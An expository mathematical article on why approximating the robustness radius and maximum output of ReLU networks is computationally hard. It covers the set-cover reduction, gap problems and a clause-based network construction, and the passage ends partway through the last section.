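# How hard it is to approximate the robustness radius and output bounds of neural networks

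## What a robustness certificate measures and what it means to approximate it

The robustness radius of a neural network classifier at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the classifier's answer. It is often tiny. Since 2013 researchers have found adversarial examples, which are inputs with almost invisible changes that fool the model, first for image classifiers and later for object detectors, speech recognisers and malware filters. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that many defences against them failed once stronger attacks were developed.

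A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the network's answer. The certified radius is at most the robustness radius and can be far smaller. For example, a certified radius of 0.001 at an input whose robustness radius is 0.5 is correct but close to useless. The usefulness of a certification algorithm therefore depends on how close to the robustness radius it is guaranteed to come in a reasonable running time. The results from complexity theory on this question are mostly discouraging.

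### The network

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. The final layer takes weighted sums only. When the set of active units is fixed, the whole network reduces to a single linear function, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input.

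A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest value. Suppose it picks class c at the input x₀. For each rival class j, the difference f_j − f_c is itself the output of a ReLU network, obtained by subtracting two rows of weights in the last layer. If this difference turns positive, the classifier no longer picks c. We can therefore study only networks F with a single output, where F(x₀) ≤ 0 and a positive value means a changed answer. With several rivals, the robustness radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each rival.

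A network with two inputs and two hidden units will serve as the example:

F(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 1, at the input x₀ = (0, 0).

At most one of the two units is active at any point, and their sum is the distance between the coordinates, |x₁ − x₂|. So F(x) = |x₁ − x₂| − 1, which is −1 at the origin, and the answer changes once the coordinates differ by more than 1. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, points out that using one such pair of units per edge of a graph gives a network whose largest output over the unit box equals the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that a split of the nodes into two groups can separate. Finding the maximum cut is a well-known hard problem.

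### The radius and the output maximum

The size of a change depends on the norm. If δ is the vector of changes to each coordinate, its ℓ₁ norm is the sum of their absolute values, its ℓ₂ norm is its straight-line length, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. A ball of radius e around x₀ is the set of inputs within distance e of x₀. For images, an ℓ∞ ball lets an attacker change every pixel by up to e, while an ℓ₁ ball limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many.

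The robustness radius R is the infimum of the distances ‖y − x₀‖ over all inputs y with F(y) > 0. The output maximum M(e) is the largest value of F on the ball of radius e around x₀. Their values for the example network are as follows.

| Norm | Shape of the ball in two dimensions | Robustness radius at the origin | Output maximum over the ball of radius e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | diamond | 1 | e − 1 |
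| ℓ₂ | circle | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | √2·e − 1 |
| ℓ∞ | square | 1/2 | 2e − 1 |

In ℓ∞ the attacker does best by raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount t. This raises x₁ − x₂ by 2t, so the answer changes as soon as t passes 1/2. The same move is the shortest in ℓ₂, where its length is √2·t, or 1/√2 at t = 1/2. In ℓ₁ only the total change matters, so raising x₁ alone by a little over 1 works as well as splitting the change between the coordinates.

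At the point (1/2, −1/2), the output is exactly 0 and the answer has not yet changed. The size of a successful change can be arbitrarily close to the radius, but there is no smallest successful change here, so the definition takes an infimum. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), uses balls without their boundary, while Weng and colleagues include it. This choice does not affect approximation.

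The choice of norm matters because, in d dimensions, the ℓ₁ size of a change can be anything from one to d times its ℓ∞ size. The example reaches the upper end of that range, with an ℓ₁ radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2 for d = 2. For an image with thousands of pixels, a guarantee that is tight in one norm may give almost no information about robustness in another. A hardness theorem for one norm also does not automatically apply to the others.

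### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius e, and checks whether any change to the input of size up to e alters the network's answer. A sound verifier never declares an unsafe network safe. A complete verifier always settles the question, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown", usually in exchange for speed. In the example, with changes measured in ℓ∞, a complete verifier confirms safety at e = 0.4 and returns a counterexample at e = 0.6, such as (0.6, −0.6), where the output is 0.2. An incomplete verifier might return "unknown" in both cases. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the true network satisfies the property.

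The same distinction holds for methods that bound the output directly. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes complete methods as those that compute the exact minimum and maximum of the output over the ball. Incomplete methods compute a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, but its certified radius is always 0, a bound that Weng and colleagues call trivial. Real verifiers can lose soundness because they compute in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can invalidate a proof. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the first complete verifiers for ReLU networks of useful size, lists replaying the solutions in exact arithmetic as future work.

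In the worst case, complete verifiers try both states of every ReLU unit, which gives 2ⁿ combinations for n units. Reluplex avoids most of that branching in practice, but Weng and colleagues report that it can still take a few hours to check a single input of a network with 300 hidden units.

Attacks bound the robustness radius from above, because every adversarial example proves that the radius is at most that example's distance from x₀. The radius therefore lies between the largest certified radius and the distance to the closest adversarial example found, and only a complete method is guaranteed to determine its exact value.

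### From output bounds to a certified radius

Most verifiers bound a network's outputs, but people usually quote a radius, which can be found from output bounds by bisection on e. The output maximum M(e) over the ball of radius e cannot decrease as e grows, since larger balls contain smaller ones, and the robustness radius is the largest e at which M(e) ≤ 0. Suppose an algorithm computes an upper bound U(e) ≥ M(e). If U(e) ≤ 0, then no input in the ball has a positive output, so e is a certified radius. If U(e) > 0, the test is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose.

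The search starts from a range of candidate radii and tests the midpoint. It moves up after a success and down after a failure, and then halves the remaining range again. Take the ℓ∞ case of the example with a deliberately crude bound. In the ball of radius e, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2e and 2e, so each hidden unit outputs at most 2e. Adding the two maxima gives U(e) = 4e − 1. The bound is loose because the two units are never active together. Starting from the range 0 to 1:

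- at e = 1/2 the bound is 1, and the test fails;
- at e = 1/4 the bound is 0, and the test succeeds;
- at e = 3/8 the bound is 1/2, and the test fails;
- at e = 5/16 the bound is 1/4, and the test fails.

The search converges to 1/4, and ten halvings determine the value to within 0.001. If the exact output maximum 2e − 1 replaces the crude bound, the same search converges to 1/2, the true radius. The gap between 1/4 and 1/2 therefore comes from the crude bound, not the bisection. Every radius that passes the test is a valid certificate, regardless of the results at the other steps.

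Fast-Lin, one of the two algorithms of Weng and colleagues, computes a lower bound on the margin f_c − f_j for each trial radius, then raises the radius if the bound is positive and lowers it if the bound is negative. One pass takes about as much computation as the matrix products in running the network, so the method can handle networks of more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core.

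Conversely, an algorithm that computes exact radii can also find output maxima. Let τ be a threshold no smaller than F(x₀), and subtract it from the network's output, which changes only the last bias. The output maximum over the ball of radius e exceeds τ exactly when the shifted network has a robustness radius below e, so bisecting on τ finds the maximum. In the example, the shifted network has ℓ∞ radius (1 + τ)/2, which is below e exactly when τ is below the output maximum, 2e − 1. The radius and the output maximum are therefore about equally hard to compute exactly, but approximate answers behave differently.

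### Why exact answers are out of reach

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. P is the class of yes/no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A proposed assignment is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one that satisfies the formula.

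A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The usual way to prove hardness is a reduction, which here is a procedure that turns any formula into a network so that the answer about the formula can be read from the answer about the network. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but almost all researchers assume they do, so hardness theorems typically include the condition "unless P = NP".

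The starting point for robustness is Katz and colleagues' result that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Exact verification means deciding whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output in a given region.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in both halves of that proof. In the membership half, Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the short proof of a "yes" answer, but did not show that such an input can be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLU units. Given the pattern, the network is linear and each unit's state is a linear constraint, so the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the first unit in the example is on and the second is off, the linear program is to maximise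 x₁ − x₂ − 1 subject to x₁ ≥ x₂, with both coordinates between −e and e. The solution is (e, −e), with the value 2e − 1.

The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the activation pattern. Sälzer and Lange note that a network with a bounded number of ReLU units is easy to verify, since one can try every pattern. They also show that the general problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness does not come from depth.

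Soltanalian defines exact verification as deciding whether a network's output stays at or below a threshold everywhere in a box of inputs. A single input that exceeds the threshold proves the network unsafe, whereas a proof of safety must cover infinitely many inputs. Deciding whether some input is unsafe is NP-complete, and deciding whether every input is safe is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A fast exact algorithm for either problem would also solve the other, but complexity theorists don't expect every safe network to have a short proof of its safety.

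### Approximation factors and additive error

Even when a problem is NP-hard to solve exactly, a polynomial-time algorithm may still approximate it well. For example, finding a graph's maximum cut is NP-hard, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm always finds a cut at least half as large as the maximum. Weng and colleagues use this example to ask whether a polynomial-time algorithm can also approximate the robustness radius within a guaranteed factor.

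The approximation factor of a certificate is the true radius divided by the certified one, R/r. It is at least 1, and 1 means a perfect certificate. An algorithm guarantees the factor a if, for every network and every input, its certified radius r satisfies

R/a ≤ r ≤ R.

The right-hand inequality is soundness, and the left-hand one limits how far r can fall below R. The factor a may be a constant such as 2, or it may grow with the size of the network. A guarantee would still be useful if a grew slowly. In the example, the crude bound gave r = 1/4 when R = 1/2, a factor of 2, but the crude method guarantees no such factor in general.

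Measured ratios need the same caution. Weng and colleagues computed ℓ∞ radii for 100 test images on a small two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with 20 units per layer. Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309, the exact radius from Reluplex averaged 0.0777, and the best attack succeeded at an average of 0.0806. The exact radius was about 2.5 times the certified one. With three layers, the averages were 0.0229 certified and 0.0682 exact, a ratio of 3.0. These are averages over ordinary images on two trained networks, whereas an approximation factor in the theorems is a worst-case guarantee that must also hold for networks deliberately designed to be difficult.

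The measurement becomes uncertain on larger networks. For a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, the same comparison gives a certified radius of 0.0308 and a radius of 0.1291 from the best attack, and Reluplex could not handle the network. The ratio of 4.2 is an upper limit on the average loss, and it does not show how much of the gap comes from the verifier and how much from the attack.

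The other measure of quality is additive error, which suits output bounds. An upper bound U on the output maximum M has additive error at most η if U − M ≤ η.

A ratio is not a useful measure of error when the true value can be zero or negative. At e = 1/2, the example's output maximum is 0 and the crude bound is 1, so no finite factor relates them, although the radius computed from the same bound is only a factor of 2 too small. Without the constant −1 in the network, the crude bound would be twice the true maximum for every e. Theorems about approximating the output maximum within a factor therefore concern networks whose maximum is positive, such as those that count clauses or edges.

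Adding a constant to a network's output leaves additive error unchanged, but rescaling the output changes it. If the weights and biases of the last layer are all multiplied by 1,000, the classifier makes the same decisions with the same radius, but every additive error grows a thousandfold. A statement about additive error therefore means little unless the scale of the weights is fixed. Some hardness results are also stated in terms of additive error. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, for networks only six units wide and under some technical conditions, there is a constant η > 0 such that approximating the worst-case output within η is NP-hard.

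### Gap problems

To prove that a factor a is unattainable, one needs a yes/no problem that any algorithm with that factor would solve. It is the gap problem, the task of telling instances with a small optimum from instances with a much larger one, with nothing in between. For the robustness radius, Weng and colleagues define it as follows. Given a network F, an input x₀ with F(x₀) ≤ 0, a distance t and a factor a > 1, distinguish two cases:

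- some y within distance t of x₀ has F(y) > 0;
- every y within distance a·t of x₀ has F(y) ≤ 0.

The algorithm may do anything on an instance that fits neither description. This makes the gap problem easier than exact verification, so a proof that the gap problem is hard is a stronger result.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees the factor a, and let r be the certified radius it returns. In the first case, the output is continuous, so we can move y slightly towards x₀ and keep F positive. The robustness radius R is therefore strictly below t, and soundness gives r ≤ R < t. In the second case, R is at least a·t, so the guarantee gives r ≥ R/a ≥ t. Answering "small" if r < t and "large" otherwise therefore solves the gap problem. So if the gap problem with factor a is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees the factor a unless P = NP.

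In the example, a = 2, the true radius is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.25. At t = 0.6 the first case applies, and the rule answers correctly because 0.25 < 0.6. At t = 0.2 the second case applies, since no change within 0.4 succeeds, and the rule is again correct because 0.25 ≥ 0.2. At t = 0.3 the true radius lies in the undefined middle, between t and 2t. The rule answers "small" here, and either answer is acceptable.

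Conversely, an algorithm for the gap problem gives an approximation algorithm by bisection on t, with a small loss of precision. An answer of "large" at t rules out the first case, so R ≥ t, and an answer of "small" rules out the second, so R ≤ a·t. Bisection finds a "large" answer and a "small" answer at nearby values of t, which together determine R to within a factor of about a.

Gap problems for the output maximum have the same form. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose output maximum is m/3 if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and at most 3m/10 if every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network's maximum is above or below 19m/60, the midpoint of the two values. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks four units wide, with one input between 0 and 1 and an output that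 is never negative. It shows that telling a minimum of 0 from a minimum of at least nearly m/8 is NP-hard, where m is here an integer given with the instance. Approximating the minimum within any finite factor is therefore also NP-hard, because the algorithm would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second.

### Why lower bounds are as hard as upper bounds

Verifiers compute lower bounds on the radius, whereas much of the theory of approximating minimisation problems is about algorithms that return an upper bound. The standard example is the greedy method for set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. The greedy method returns a cover that may be larger than necessary, so its size is an upper bound on the minimum. If lower bounds were easier to compute, hardness results about upper bounds might not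 apply to verifiers.

Weng and colleagues dispose of this hope in two lines. If R/a ≤ r ≤ R, multiply everything by a:

R ≤ a·r ≤ a·R.

If a verifier guarantees a factor of a and certifies a radius r, then a·r is an upper bound on the true radius and is within a factor of a of it. For example, a verifier that guarantees a factor of 2 and certifies 1/4 also shows that the radius is at most 1/2. Similarly, dividing an upper bound by a gives a lower bound if the upper bound is within a factor of a of the true value. This reasoning applies to both the size of the smallest set cover and the network problem.

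Multiplying a certified radius r by a ratio a gives an upper bound on the true radius only if the ratio is guaranteed. Multiplying the larger digit network's 0.0308 by 2.5, because 2.5 was the ratio on a smaller network, bounds nothing. Even with a guarantee, a·r only shows that an adversarial example exists within any distance greater than a·r, whereas an attack produces the example itself. An algorithm that finds near-optimal adversarial examples therefore does more than approximate the radius, so a proof that approximating the radius is hard applies to attackers and verifiers alike. Weng and colleagues derived such a result from the known hardness of approximating set cover. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ₁ radius of a ReLU network with n hidden units within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows.

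## The set-cover proof that the smallest adversarial change is hard to approximate

Weng and colleagues prove their (1 − o(1)) ln n theorem about the ℓ₁ radius by turning a set cover instance into a network whose radius is proportional to the size of the smallest cover. A verifier that approximated the radius well would approximate the size of the smallest cover equally well, and earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP. The argument is sound, but the neuron count in the theorem and the running time in its corollary both need some correction.

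### Set cover and the greedy method

An instance of set cover has n elements and d sets, and every element belongs to at least one set. A cover is a selection of sets that together contain all the elements, and k is the size of the smallest cover. For example, if the elements are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the sets are S₁ = {1, 2}, S₂ = {3, 4}, S₃ = {1, 3} and S₄ = {2}, then no single set contains every element, but S₁ and S₂ together do, so k = 2.

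The greedy method repeatedly picks the set that contains the most uncovered elements, until every element is covered. In the example, S₁, S₂ and S₃ tie for the first pick. If the method picks S₃, elements 2 and 4 remain. No set contains both, so the method uses three sets instead of two.

The loss can grow with n, but only slowly. The k sets that cover everything also cover whatever remains at any stage, so at least one of them contains at least a 1/k share of the remaining elements. The greedy pick covers at least as many. After t picks, fewer than n·e^(−t/k) elements remain, so none remain once t reaches k ln n. The greedy cover therefore has at most k ln n sets, rounded up. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, credits Johnson and Lovász with algorithms that achieved this ln n factor in the 1970s.

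### Why no fast algorithm does better

Proving that the greedy factor is essentially the best possible took about twenty years. In Melder's account, Lund and Yannakakis ruled out factors below a quarter of log n in 1994, and Feige ruled out c ln n for every c < 1 in 1998. Both results assume more than P ≠ NP, because their reductions take slightly more than polynomial time. Moshkovitz then replaced Feige's assumption with P ≠ NP plus an unproved conjecture, and Dinur and Steurer's *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proved the part of the conjecture that her argument needs. Approximating set cover within (1 − α) ln n is therefore NP-hard for every fixed α > 0.

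Their reduction starts from a puzzle called label cover, in which each node of a graph must receive a label from a list and each edge has a rule that the labels at its two ends must satisfy. Dinur and Steurer showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some labelling satisfies every edge from puzzles where no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges. This fraction shrinks like any chosen power of 1/log n. They obtained it by combining several copies of a puzzle into one and bounding how quickly the best achievable fraction falls.

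The logarithm comes from a gadget that Feige introduced, which consists of a block of m points and many random partitions of it into q parts. The q parts of one partition cover the block. If every part has to come from a different partition, covering the block takes about q ln m parts, because each new part contains about 1/q of the points still uncovered, as in the greedy analysis. The reduction attaches such blocks to the puzzle and builds one set for each pair of a node and a label. Labels that fit together supply parts from the same partition, so a solvable puzzle gives a small cover. In an unsolvable puzzle, most blocks receive parts from different partitions, and every cover is larger by a factor of at least (1 − 4/q) ln m.

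Weng and colleagues state the bound as (1 − o(1)) ln n, which also includes factors such as ln n − ln ln n, whose ratio to ln n tends to 1. The set-cover theorem does not rule out these factors, but it does rule out (1 − α) ln n for each fixed α > 0. The abstract of their paper uses 0.99 ln n, which avoids this problem.

### From sets to a network

A warm-up version of the proof uses networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1. There is one input u_j per set, and u_j = 1 means that the set is in the selection. For each element i, a hidden unit computes

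φ_i = 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of u_j over the sets that contain i),

which is 1 if the selection contains element i and 0 otherwise. The output is ReLU(φ₁ + … + φ_n − n + 1), which is positive only when every φ_i is 1. Starting from the all-zero input, the ℓ₁ size of a change is the number of inputs switched to 1, so the smallest change that makes the output positive has size k.

With real-valued inputs this network no longer works, because an attacker can select a fraction of a set. Suppose there are three elements and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, so k = 2. Setting every input to 0.34 gives each φ_i the value 0.68, and the output is 2.04 − 3 + 1 = 0.04, so the attack succeeds with a total change of 1.02, about half of k. The real-valued radius of the warm-up network is easy to compute. The sum of the φ_i is a concave function, so the successful inputs form a convex region, and linear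 programming finds the point in it closest to the origin in ℓ₁.

The main proof therefore needs a network that gives no credit for fractions. Weng and colleagues build it in three stages. First, each input u_j passes through two ReLU units:

t_j = −ReLU(1/d − u_j) + ReLU(u_j − 1 + 1/d).

For inputs between 0 and 1, t_j rises from −1/d to 0 as u_j goes from 0 to 1/d, stays at 0 until u_j reaches 1 − 1/d, and then rises to 1/d. For each element i, the network computes v_i, the maximum of t_j over the sets that contain i. The output F is the minimum of all the v_i. ReLU units can compute these maxima and minima, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). At the origin every t_j is −1/d, so F is also −1/d and the classifier labels the origin negative.

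In the example with four sets, 1/d is 0.25 and t_j is positive only when u_j exceeds 0.75. Here is how several changes from the origin compare.

| Input | ℓ₁ size | Values of t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.76, 0.76, 0, 0) | 1.52 | 0.01, 0.01, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.01 |
| (0.76, 0, 0.76, 0) | 1.52 | 0.01, −0.25, 0.01, −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) | 2.28 | −0.25, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 |
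| (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The change in the top row selects S₁ and S₂, which form a cover, and the output turns positive. Selecting S₁ and S₃ takes a change of the same size but leaves out element 4, so v₄ = t₂ = −0.25 keeps the output from turning positive. S₂, S₃ and S₄ also form a cover, but selecting them takes a larger change. The change in the bottom row is twice the radius, spread evenly over the inputs, and still does not alter the answer.

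### Why the radius is proportional to the smallest cover

The proof reduces to showing that, for any real input y, F(y) is positive exactly when the sets with y_j > 1 − 1/d form a cover. Suppose there are at least two sets, so that 1/d ≤ 1 − 1/d. Then at most one of the two ReLU units that feed into t_j is active at a time, and t_j is positive exactly when y_j > 1 − 1/d. The maximum v_i is positive exactly when at least one set containing element i has a positive t_j. The minimum F is positive exactly when every v_i is positive.

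This gives a lower bound and an upper bound on the radius:

- If F(y) > 0, at least k of the coordinates exceed 1 − 1/d, because no cover is smaller than k. The ℓ₁ size of y is therefore more than k(1 − 1/d).
- Conversely, choose a smallest cover, set its k inputs to 1 − 1/d + η for some small η > 0, and leave the others at 0. The output is positive and the ℓ₁ size is k(1 − 1/d + η), which comes as close to k(1 − 1/d) as desired.

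The ℓ₁ radius at the origin is therefore exactly (1 − 1/d)·k. In the example this is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the attack of size 1.52 is nearly as small as possible.

Such a reduction has two halves, completeness and soundness (unrelated to the soundness of verifiers). Completeness means that a small cover gives a small successful change, and soundness means that if every cover is large, so is every successful change. Weng and colleagues prove the two halves separately, for inputs between 0 and 1. They set the inputs of the cover to 1 rather than just above 1 − 1/d, which shrinks the ratio between the large and small cases by a factor of 1 − 1/d. This loss is harmless because it vanishes as d grows, but the exact formula avoids it and also holds for inputs outside the unit box.

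Suppose a verifier guarantees an approximation factor a. For this network, it returns a certified radius r between R/a and R, where R = (1 − 1/d)·k. Dividing r by 1 − 1/d gives a number between k/a and k, which estimates the size of the smallest cover within the same factor a. If a were at most (1 − α) ln n, this estimate would separate the solvable puzzles of Dinur and Steurer from the unsolvable ones.

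The layer of t_j is unnecessary. For any threshold c > 0, let the output be c subtracted from the minimum, over elements i, of the largest u_j among the sets containing i. The output is positive exactly when the sets with u_j > c form a cover, so the ℓ₁ radius at the origin is c·k, where k is the size of the smallest cover. With c = 1 the radius is k. If the inputs are pixel values that must stay between 0 and 1, c = 1/2 works. A decision tree can compare an input with a threshold directly, so the reduction also applies to ensembles of trees.

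The simplified network also shows where the hardness comes from. In the instance with three sets, (1.01, 1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01, 1.01) are both successful attacks when c = 1, but their midpoint, (0.505, 1.01, 0.505), fails because neither set that contains element 1 has an input above the threshold. The successful inputs therefore do not form a convex region, so linear programming alone cannot find the closest one.

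### What n counts

The conference version by Weng and colleagues and the full version both define n as the number of neurons, but in the proof n is the number of elements in the set-cover instance. These numbers are nearly equal in the warm-up network, which has one hidden neuron per element plus one output neuron. The network for real inputs has many more neurons than elements.

To count them, let E be the sum of the sizes of all the sets. The t_j need 2d units. Taking the maximum of f numbers takes f − 1 pairwise comparisons, so the maxima need E − n comparisons in total and the minimum needs another n − 1. If the network has skip connections, which pass a value unchanged to a later layer, each comparison costs one unit and the total is

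N = 2d + E − 1.

In the example, E is 7, so N = 8 + 7 − 1 = 14, compared with n = 4. A strictly layered network has to carry the value b in max(a, b) forward as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). This takes three units per comparison, plus some units to hold values while others are compared. The example then has 28 units if none are shared. In general, N is at most a constant times n·d.

The theorem therefore has to be converted from n to N, and a careless conversion loses much of the constant. If the hard set-cover instances had as many sets as elements, N could be as large as about n², and ln N would be about 2 ln n. The proof would then rule out a factor of about 0.5 ln N, which is still logarithmic but has a much smaller constant than the 0.99 ln n in the abstract.

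The instances of Dinur and Steurer are much more lopsided than this, and their sizes rescue the constant. Let s be the size of the puzzle after its last transformation. The gadget uses blocks of m = s^q points, so the instance has at most s^(q+1) elements. It has one set per node and label, which makes at most about s² sets. Multiplying these two numbers, the network has at most about s^(q+3) units, up to a constant factor. The gap between solvable and unsolvable puzzles is

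(1 − 4/q)·ln m = (q − 4) ln s.

Since ln N is at most about (q + 3) ln s, the gap is at least (q − 4)/(q + 3) times ln N. This fraction is 1/2 at q = 11, passes 0.99 near q = 700, and approaches 1 as q grows. So the theorem holds for any constant below 1 when n is the number of neurons, although Weng and colleagues do not give this argument.

The exponent q also determines how large the networks in the proof are. At q = 700, even the smallest conceivable puzzle leads to more than 2⁷⁰⁰ elements, and no network will ever have that many units. Smaller values of q give smaller instances, but at q = 4 the proven gap disappears. The proof therefore doesn't show whether approximating the radius of small networks is hard. The logarithmic bound is also weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 hidden units, ln N is about 9.2, so even if the bound applied there directly, it would not rule out an algorithm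 that always comes within a factor of 10.

In the simplified network built from set cover, anyone who knows the underlying sets can certify a radius within a factor of ln n + 1 of the true one. The greedy method finds a cover whose size g is at least the minimum k and at most k(ln n + 1), so c·g/(ln n + 1) is a valid certified radius. This family of networks therefore cannot support a hardness result much beyond the logarithm. Later papers use other constructions to prove stronger hardness results and to cover the ℓ∞ norm, where the set-cover network does not help.

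### Other norms

The network is the same whichever norm measures the attack, so its radius in other norms follows from the same equivalence. A successful change must push at least k coordinates above 1 − 1/d, and the cheapest one pushes exactly k of them just above it. The radii at the origin are

| Norm | Radius of the network | Radius in the example | Factor that the proof rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
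| ℓ₁ | (1 − 1/d)·k | 1.5 | (1 − α) ln N |
| ℓ₂ | (1 − 1/d)·√k | about 1.06 | √((1 − α) ln N) |
| ℓ∞ | 1 − 1/d | 0.75 | none |

In ℓ₂, covers that differ in size by a factor a give radii that differ by a factor √a, so the hardness factor shrinks to the square root of the logarithm, which is about 3 at 10,000 units. Weng and colleagues state the theorem only for ℓ₁, but the ℓ₂ version follows directly from their construction.

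In ℓ∞ the size of a perturbation is its largest single change, so raising every input by some amount is no larger a perturbation than raising one input by that amount. Selecting all the sets always gives a cover, and it takes a perturbation of size just above 1 − 1/d, whatever the size of the smallest cover. The radius is therefore known in advance, and computing it gives no information about k. Giving each input its own threshold does not fix this. The attacker then needs a cover whose highest threshold is as low as possible, and adding the sets in increasing order of threshold until they cover everything finds one.

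Fast-Lin, the verifier that Weng and colleagues present alongside the theorem, runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP there are networks on which its ℓ₁ certificate falls short of the exact radius by a factor of about ln N. The theorem has no bearing on the gap measured on small digit networks, where Fast-Lin's certified radii were 2.5 to 3 times smaller than the exact ones, because that comparison was in ℓ∞.

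### Algorithms slower than polynomial time

A proof that assumes only P ≠ NP does not rule out an algorithm that approximates the radius in slightly more than polynomial time. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proposed a stronger assumption in 1998, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, meaning that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every formula with n variables in time O(2^(εn)).

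As a corollary, Weng and colleagues show that under the exponential time hypothesis, there is a fixed constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm running in time 2^(o(n^c)) approximates the ℓ₁ radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. A polynomial-size reduction turns a formula into a network, so a fast enough algorithm for the network would solve the formula in subexponential time.

The restriction to a fixed α matters because the reduction of Dinur and Steurer produces larger set-cover instances as the approximation factor (1 − α) ln n approaches ln n. The instance size grows like the size of the original problem raised to a power proportional to 1/α, so the running time that can be ruled out falls as α shrinks. Under an assumption weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they show that the time needed to approximate set cover within this factor is 2^(n^Θ(α)), where the exponent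 Θ(α) goes to 0 as the factor approaches ln n.

A simple algorithm shows why no proof could do better for set cover. It runs the greedy method until at most n^α elements remain, which takes about (1 − α)·k ln n picks by the earlier analysis. It then finds the smallest cover of the remaining elements exactly by working through all their subsets, which takes about 2^(n^α) steps and adds at most k sets. The resulting cover has at most k·((1 − α) ln n + 2) sets. For any fixed exponent c, choosing α smaller than c makes this algorithm faster than the corollary would allow, with a factor that is still a constant fraction below ln n.

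The set-cover proof does support a version in which the exponent depends on the approximation factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for every α > 0 there is a constant c(α) > 0 such that no algorithm running in time 2^(o(N^c(α))) approximates the ℓ₁ radius of networks with N hidden units within a factor of (1 − α) ln N. For a factor such as 0.5 ln N, this still excludes every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, or even in quasi-polynomial time N^((ln N)^k) for a constant k. Proving a single exponent for all factors up to ln N would require starting from a problem that is harder to approximate than set cover.

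## Why the largest output of a ReLU network is hard to approximate

The set-cover network has a known radius in ℓ∞, so it gives no hardness result for the norm that verifiers use most. The unit box, where every input lies between 0 and 1, is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point with every coordinate equal to 1/2. Approximating a network's largest output over this box is hard even with one hidden layer and small weights. Two short constructions prove this, one from logical formulas and one from graphs.

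### The clause network

Soltanalian's construction starts from a formula whose clauses each join three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input x_i per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value ℓ of a literal is x_i for the variable itself and 1 − x_i for its negation, so at intermediate inputs a literal is partly true. Each clause has four hidden units:

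- three literal units, one per literal, which compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) and enter the output with weight 2/3;
- one overflow unit, which computes ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the clause's three literal values, and enters the output with weight −1.

The output is the sum of the contributions from all the clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, each true literal adds 1/3 to its clause's contribution, and the overflow unit subtracts any excess over 1/3.

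| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

At such an input the output is therefore one third of the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Let m be the number of clauses and u* the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Soltanalian's identity is

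output maximum over the unit box = (m − u*)/3.

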